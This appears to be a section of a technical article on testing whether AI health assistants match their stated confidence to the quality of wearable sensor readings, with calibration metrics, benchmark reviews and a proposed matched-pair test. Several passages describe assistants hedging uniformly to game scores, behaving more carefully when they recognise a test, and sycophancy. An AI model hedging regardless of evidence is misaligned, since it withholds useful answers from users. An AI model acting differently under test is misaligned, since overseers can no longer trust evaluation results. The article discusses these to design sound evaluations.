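| Specific | "Your watch estimates your VO2 max at 38 from your pulse and movement. In a test of 35 adults, most of them young and very fit, this model usually read too low, so your true figure could be anywhere from 32 to 56. That range is too wide to tell whether you are fit. If you need to know for your training or health, a treadmill test would tell you." |

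The bare answer is the most misleading. Schneider and colleagues' results suggest that people will assume good evidence supports it. Its comparison with the average is also probably wrong, because the corrected estimate calculated earlier was 43, slightly above average.

The disclaimer doesn't correct that comparison or show how large the error might be. None of these experiments tested a wellness disclaimer, so its effect on readers is uncertain. But even someone who read it carefully would still think their fitness was below average.

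The over-hedged answer, by contrast, expresses too much doubt. It opens with the phrase that nobody relied on in *Relying on the Unreliable*, followed by the kind of sentence that reduced trust most in the 2020 experiments. A person who then ignored the reading would lose information. The hedge also puts the doubt in the wrong place, because the assistant knows that the watch shows 38 and the uncertainty lies in how the watch arrived at that number.

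The specific answer has the best support. It keeps the range in the sentence, where people will see it, and explains what the range means, which readers of the unemployment figures could not work out for themselves. Mentioning the 35 adults conveys the indirect uncertainty. This may lower trust, which is appropriate for this reading. The phrase "usually read too low" has the least evidence behind it, because some people may add six units and take 44 as their true value.

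It is also about 70 words long, within the range of lengths that made Steyvers and colleagues' participants more confident without making them more accurate. For a casual question, a shorter version would do: "Your watch shows 38, but it often reads low, and your true VO2 max could be anywhere from 32 to 56. You'd need a treadmill test to know whether you're fit." This version leaves out the study, so the assistant should add it for anyone who differs much from the study's volunteers.

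## Testing whether confidence follows input quality

An assistant that warns about a watch's VO2 max estimate may have allowed for the watch's error, or it may attach the same warning to every number. A developer can't tell which from one answer, and has to compare answers based on good inputs with answers based on poor ones. The usual calibration scores don't include that comparison.

### Why a perfect calibration score can hide the problem

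Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions using a good device's readings and 100 using a poor device's, and always states 75% confidence. It gets 90 right with the good device and 60 with the poor one. All 200 answers fall into one confidence group, and 150 of them (75%) are right, so the assistant's expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Yet it is 15 points underconfident with the good device and 15 points overconfident with the poor one.

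The Brier score detects some of this. It is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

The assistant that always states 75% has a Brier score of 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875, where lower is better. An assistant that stated 90% with the good device and 60% with the poor one would score 0.09 on the first half and 0.24 on the second, an average of 0.165. The difference of 0.0225 is the square of the first assistant's 15-point error on each half.

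Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always stating its average accuracy, whereas the Brier score is best only when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies. But a Brier score of 0.1875 would have been the best possible if both devices had led to right answers 75% of the time, so a developer can recognise it as a poor score only by separating the results by device.

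AUROC, which here measures how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, has a different weakness in that it depends only on the order of the stated confidences. It is 0.50 for the assistant that always states 75% and 0.70 for the one that states 90% and 60%. An assistant that stated 99% and 95% instead would also score 0.70.

Differences between questions can also make all three scores look good. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A confidence estimate that ignored the answer and used only the question's difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Similarly, an assistant that is more confident about heart rate than about sleep stages might score well overall and still trust a good sleep tracker and a bad one equally.

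Developers rarely publish even ordinary calibration scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe the check as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases.

### Benchmarks that take the readings as true

Several benchmarks test language models on wearable data. One of them, *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 models on 4,084 multiple-choice questions about the records of 200 real people, with up to 500 days of daily measurements per person. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72.9% correctly, Claude Opus 4.6 60.2%, and the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, 19.6%. Guessing among the ten options would score 10%.

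WearableQA tests whether a model can read the recorded data, and a model would gain nothing by questioning the data. A fixed program computes each right answer from the recorded values. For example, it can count resting heart rate as raised if the rate is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the person's average for the previous 28 days, even if the rise came from a new watch. The prompt gives the person's age, sex, measurements and blood results, but has no field for the device or its error, so a model has little basis for questioning the watch's readings.

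Lee and colleagues' records contain real device noise, but their quality checks remove many of the questions where noise would matter most. When they found a pattern in the data, the answer had to stay the same when they left out any single day, and in at least 80% of 30 random resamples of the days. They also rejected cases close to a boundary. This is sensible for a multiple-choice test, which needs one clear answer, but an assistant most needs to be unsure about close calls. Resampling also can't reveal a bias that affects every day equally.

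A test of confidence depends on the skill that WearableQA measures. GPT-5.4 got 45.0% of the calculation questions right when it only read the data, and 72.9% when it could run Python code. A model that misreads a record might seem to be ignoring the watch's error, so the test should use simple records or let the model run code.

*WEQA* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,123 questions from four datasets, comes closer to testing doubt. As in WearableQA, a program computes the answers to questions such as "What was my average heart rate four days ago?" from the sensor data. For predictions, though, the right answer comes from a source outside the sensor, such as a PCR test for COVID-19 or a cuff reading for blood pressure, so a model can read the signal correctly and still be wrong.

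Their system, also called WEQA, sends each question to suitable analysis tools and specialised models. It reached a balanced accuracy of 83.9% on yes-or-no predictions, compared with 59.2% for the best other system. It also checks its draft answer and weakens claims that rest on poor evidence. When Zhang and colleagues removed this check, medical students still rated the answers 3.9 out of 5 for accuracy, but their usefulness rating fell from 4.0 to 3.6. The raters seem to have valued the check, but nobody scored whether the answers' stated confidence matched the quality of the evidence.

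Google's tests of PH-LLM, a version of Gemini trained for sleep and fitness coaching, have a similar limit. *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching* (Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 79% on a sleep-medicine exam, against 76% for a sample of human experts. Exam questions test general knowledge and involve no readings from the person asking. The researchers also used 857 case studies. According to the earlier preprint, *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (2024), experts based their fitness advice on 30 days of wearable data. If the watch was wrong, the experts and the model probably started from the same wrong number, and the model could match the experts without allowing for the error.

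A third task was to predict how well people said they had slept. Their reports don't depend on the watch, but how rested someone feels isn't a reference measurement of sleep.

### What HealthBench counts as uncertainty

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, has a theme for answering under uncertainty. The benchmark uses 48,562 different grading criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Physicians wrote the criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A response's score is the points it earns divided by the total points of the positive criteria.

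In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, a test of their own company's product, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe an example in which a user demands a definitive cause for a headache and refuses to give more information. A response earns five points for hedging, and five for answering the query and recommending professional advice. That scoring is reasonable for this conversation, but an assistant that hedged and recommended a doctor in every conversation would also get full marks here. The example therefore can't show whether an assistant's doubt depends on the evidence.

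The benchmark's labels don't cover faulty measurements well either. They divide uncertainty into reducible uncertainty, such as missing context or an unclear question, and irreducible uncertainty, which is genuine medical ambiguity (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*). Neither label fits a clear question that includes a VO2 max reading of 38 that is six units too low. Some of the 5,000 conversations may include a doubtful reading, but these labels would not identify them.

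Related work has the same gap. *ClinAlign* (2026) defines irreducible uncertainty as uncertainty that a conversation can't resolve and that requires an examination, a test or "objective measurement". This definition treats measurement as a way to resolve uncertainty, but a watch's measurements are often the source of it. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) includes an example of hedging about the evidence for a treatment, in which a response loses ten points if it claims that saffron tea works as well as antidepressants for mild depression. A model could learn to handle that question well and still treat every sensor reading as accurate.

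### Words that match the model's own consistency

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested something closer to the wording that users see. They compared how decisively a model words a claim with how consistently it makes that claim. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, splits an answer into claims and rates the decisiveness of each from 0 to 1. The researchers then generate 20 more answers to the same question and calculate the share that support each claim. The score for one answer is:

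faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − consistency|

Without special instructions, the 16 models tested in MetaFaith had average scores between 0.36 and 0.54, roughly what random levels of decisiveness would give. The models used decisive wording even when their repeated answers disagreed. The paper's method, also called MetaFaith, is to instruct a model to reflect on its own confidence before answering. It improved scores by up to 61%.

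This kind of test would probably have caught the problem with Fowler's heart-health grades, which ranged from F to B although each was presented as a verdict. But it can't catch an error in the watch. Suppose someone whose watch shows a VO2 max of 38 asks whether their true value is below 40, and the assistant answers "Yes, it is" all 21 times. Decisiveness and consistency are both 1, so the answer gets a perfect score, even though the earlier Apple Watch calculation put the chance that the true value is below 40 at only 25%.

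The score may even favour the worse assistant. An assistant that allows for the watch's error might answer "It's probably above 40" every time. Its consistency is still 1, but if the judge rates "probably" at 0.7, its faithfulness is only 0.7. The result depends on how the judge separates a claim from its hedge, but the measure treats all doubt, including doubt about an input, as doubt about what the model would answer next time.

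The results also suggest that faithfulness and accuracy need separate tests, because a developer could improve one and worsen the other without noticing. Liu and colleagues calculated Brier scores from each model's consistency and compared them with its faithfulness across datasets. The correlation was positive for all 16 models, ranging from 0.04 to 0.66. A higher Brier score means less accurate confidence, so a model's confidence was, if anything, less accurate on datasets where it was more faithful. Two methods designed to match confidence to accuracy also cut faithfulness from more than 0.5 to less than 0.3 in the four models tested.

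### Matched cases that differ in one detail

A better test would ask an assistant the same question about the same person and change only the quality of the reading. Several of the studies described here have tried parts of the design proposed below, but none has run all of it on sensor data.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, used a similar design for factual questions. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several acceptable answers, and one left out information needed to answer it. They scored how well a model's stated confidence ranked its answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The average score was 0.61 for questions with a single answer and 0.26 for those with several. Because the questions in a set share a subject, the drop is easier to attribute to the kind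 of uncertainty.

For sensor data, each set would start from a base case. A person asks whether their VO2 max is below 40, their device shows 38, and similar people average 42 with an SD of 8 (the illustrative prior used earlier). The tester would then change one detail and recalculate the answer. The heart-rate-variability rows use the illustrative errors from the discussion of averaging.

| Detail that changes | First version | Second version | How the right answer changes |
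|---|---|---|---|
| Stated error (SD), no bias | 2 units | 6 units | Chance of a value below 40 falls from 82% to 55% |
| Device | Apple Watch Series 10 | Google Pixel Watch 3 | Chance rises from 25% to 52% |
| Wear time, for average heart-rate variability | 30 nights | 3 nights | Error SD rises from 5.3 to 7.6 milliseconds |
| Software, for a 10-millisecond rise in variability | Same in both months | New algorithm in the second month | The rise was clearly above the detectable change (5.1) and is now below it (14.8) |
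| Strap colour | Black | Blue | No change |

The software row assumes that an update changes the bias as much as a new device would. A tester who doesn't know how the error grows with wear time can score only the direction of the change in confidence.

The assistant's confidence for each version should match the posterior from Bayes' rule, as in the earlier tests with stated accuracies. A simpler rule, such as "a worse device should mean lower confidence", would sometimes be wrong. Without any reading, the chance that this person is below 40 is 40%. A reading of 38 raises that chance to 82% if it comes from an accurate device, but lowers it to 25% if it comes from a watch that usually reads 6 units low. With that watch, the person is probably above 40, so an assistant that said "below 40" and only added "I'm not sure" would still be favoring the less likely answer.

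The tester should run each device pair twice, once with only the watches' names and once with their error figures. If the assistant gets only the second version right, it can use the figures but doesn't have them, and the developer can fix this by supplying them. If it gets both wrong, supplying the figures won't be enough.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) trace the source of a wrong answer by asking a model for its prior, the probability of the evidence if a claim is true and if it is false, and its posterior. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate what the posterior should be, given the model's other numbers, and compare that with the posterior it stated. Suppose a model gives a 30% prior for hypertension and puts the chance of an alert at 41% with hypertension and 8% without it. Its posterior after an alert should be 69%, so if it states 90%, it has combined its own numbers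 incorrectly. But a model that wrongly believes an alert is almost always right can reach 90% with consistent arithmetic. For sensors, the probabilities used to calculate the correct posterior must therefore come from validation studies, not from the model.

### Scoring one pair

Take the first row of the table. The right answers are 82% for the device with an error of 2 units and 55% for the one with an error of 6. Four imaginary assistants might respond like this:

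| Assistant | Error of 2 units | Error of 6 units | Average miss, in points | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 82% | 55% | 0 | 1 |
| Always the same | 68% | 68% | 13.5 | 0 |
| Barely responds | 85% | 80% | 14 | 0.2 |
| Overreacts | 95% | 40% | 14 | 2.0 |
| Too low throughout | 65% | 38% | 17 | 1 |

The average miss measures calibration within each quality level. With many cases, the tester would group them by device or stated error and calculate each group's gap between confidence and the target. This prevents the 15-point errors in the two-device example from cancelling out.

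The slope measures how far confidence moves when the right answer moves:

slope = change in stated confidence / change in target

For the assistant that barely responds, this is (85 − 80) / (82 − 55) = 0.2. Over many pairs, the tester would fit a line through all the changes. The first three assistants miss by almost the same amount, but for different reasons, and only the slope distinguishes them. The last one follows input quality perfectly, but its confidence is 17 points too low each time, so the slope alone isn't enough either.

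Advice should have its own score, because a change in confidence changes the right advice only if it crosses a decision threshold. Suppose the assistant should recommend an easier training plan when the chance of a VO2 max below 40 is above 70%. It should then recommend the plan to the person with the accurate device and suggest a treadmill test to the person with the less accurate one. If each assistant's advice follows its confidence, the one that barely responds to device accuracy would recommend the plan to both people, while the one that overreacts would advise both correctly despite its poor percentages.

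In other pairs, such as the earlier case of a 65-year-old overdue for a blood-pressure check, the advice should stay the same. The tester should give credit only when the assistant handles both versions of a pair correctly, as in the earlier test of when agents should hold back.

The last score is how stable the stated confidence is when an irrelevant detail changes. The tester would vary the strap colour, the order of the fields or the wording of the question, and calculate how much the confidence changes. The tester would also repeat an identical prompt to get a baseline. If confidence varies by 5 percentage points between identical prompts, the drop from 85% to 80% in the table could be due to chance.

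A model can appear stable by always stating the same confidence. Xia and colleagues reworded instructions in ten ways and also compared a model's confidence in answers with different meanings. On two sets of questions, stated confidence scored 0.98 and 0.99 out of 1 for staying the same when only the wording changed, but just 0.03 and 0.07 for distinguishing different answers. A developer who published only the first pair of scores would make a nearly fixed confidence figure look excellent.

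If a user adds "I think I'm really unfit", that is weak evidence about their fitness, even if it seems irrelevant, so the assistant can reasonably shift its estimate a little. Atwell and colleagues attribute the same opinion either to the user or to someone else, and count only the extra shift towards the user's view as sycophancy, a tendency to agree too readily. For fitness, some of that extra shift could be reasonable, because people may know more about their own bodies than a friend does.

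### Checking the target against real measurements

A computed posterior is only as accurate as the prior and error figures behind it. In the earlier example of a reading of 34, different choices of these figures moved the chance of low fitness from under 1% to 35%. The test therefore also needs real recordings paired with reference measurements, to check whether claims with a target of 55% are right about 55% of the time.

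This takes more data than most validation studies provide. With 35 people, as in the Series 10 study, an observed accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, which is larger than the error in the two-device example. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 people at each quality level. Apple's hypertension study, with 1,863 people, was large enough. One of the datasets in WEQA pairs optical recordings from the finger with cuff readings. Sleep laboratories produce hundreds of labelled epochs per night, but errors within a night are linked, so the number of sleepers matters more than the number of epochs.

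A test could use both kinds of case. A program can easily generate thousands of matched pairs, which is enough to measure the slope precisely. Testers could then use a smaller set of real recordings to check whether the targets are realistic. Real recordings also contain the ordinary errors of a working watch, which the planted errors in the earlier tool experiments may not resemble.

### Ways to pass without allowing for error

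An assistant could learn to hedge whenever the word "watch" appears and still do well on any test that compares watches with laboratory equipment, because the laboratory equipment is usually more accurate. To catch this, the tester should include accurate watch readings, such as resting heart rate, and poor readings from medical equipment, such as a blood pressure cuff reading taken just after climbing stairs. Some comparisons could use invented products, with error figures that make the watch more accurate than the laboratory device. The assistant's confidence should then follow the error figures rather than the device names.

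Uniform caution is the next easiest strategy. It gets a slope of zero in the matched test, but human graders may still like it, and the headache example from HealthBench rewards it. Ordinary accuracy benchmarks reward guessing instead. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research showing that most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A developer who trained on both kinds of benchmark would reward confidence in one and hedging in the other, regardless of the quality of the reading. The matched test should include plenty of cases where the device is good and a confident answer is right, so that needless hedging lowers the score.

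Models can also find shortcuts in the questions. In an early version of WearableQA, a few predictable pairs of measurements, such as steps and active calories, were so often the right answer that models could solve many questions without seeing the data. Lee and colleagues revised the questions, and in the final version Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 60.2% to 17.3% when they withheld the wearable data. A similar check would work here. If the tester removes the reading, the assistant's answer should return to the 40% prior. If it still states 82%, that answer isn't based on the reading.

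A harder problem is that an assistant may recognise the test. People rarely give a chatbot the standard deviation of their watch's error, so a prompt that includes it looks like an exam question and may make the assistant unusually careful. Asking for a percentage may also trigger a calculation that the assistant would skip in an ordinary reply. The tester can reduce these risks by putting the error figures in the device data, where a real app might send them, and asking an ordinary question such as "Am I fit?" in the middle of a longer conversation. Each conversation should contain only one version of a pair. The tester could also compare the results with answers to real users, with their permission. This would show whether the assistant is less careful outside the test, but it couldn't prove that the assistant never recognises one.

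Grading is again a problem with ordinary replies, because someone has to decide how confident "it's probably a bit low" is. In MetaFaith, the best result among several judge models and prompts was a correlation of about 0.67 with human ratings of decisiveness, and an earlier scoring prompt reached only 0.21. Human graders are imperfect too. The medical students who rated WEQA gave identical scores only 55% of the time, although 84% of their scores were within one point of each other.

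Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 grading decisions in HealthBench. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was unclear, but not when the medicine itself was ambiguous. This suggests that grading criteria should state the device's error and the right range for the answer. This would probably reduce disagreement only slightly, since the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of its variation.

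If a reply contains a number, a program can compare it with the target. For replies in words, several readers could each estimate the probability that the reply conveys, without knowing which version of the case produced it, because a reader who knew that the device was poor might see more doubt in the same sentence. If one reader's estimate is typically off by 15 points, the estimated difference between two replies is typically off by about 21. That error is nearly as large as the 27-point change in the worked pair, but averaging over 20 pairs would reduce it to about 5.
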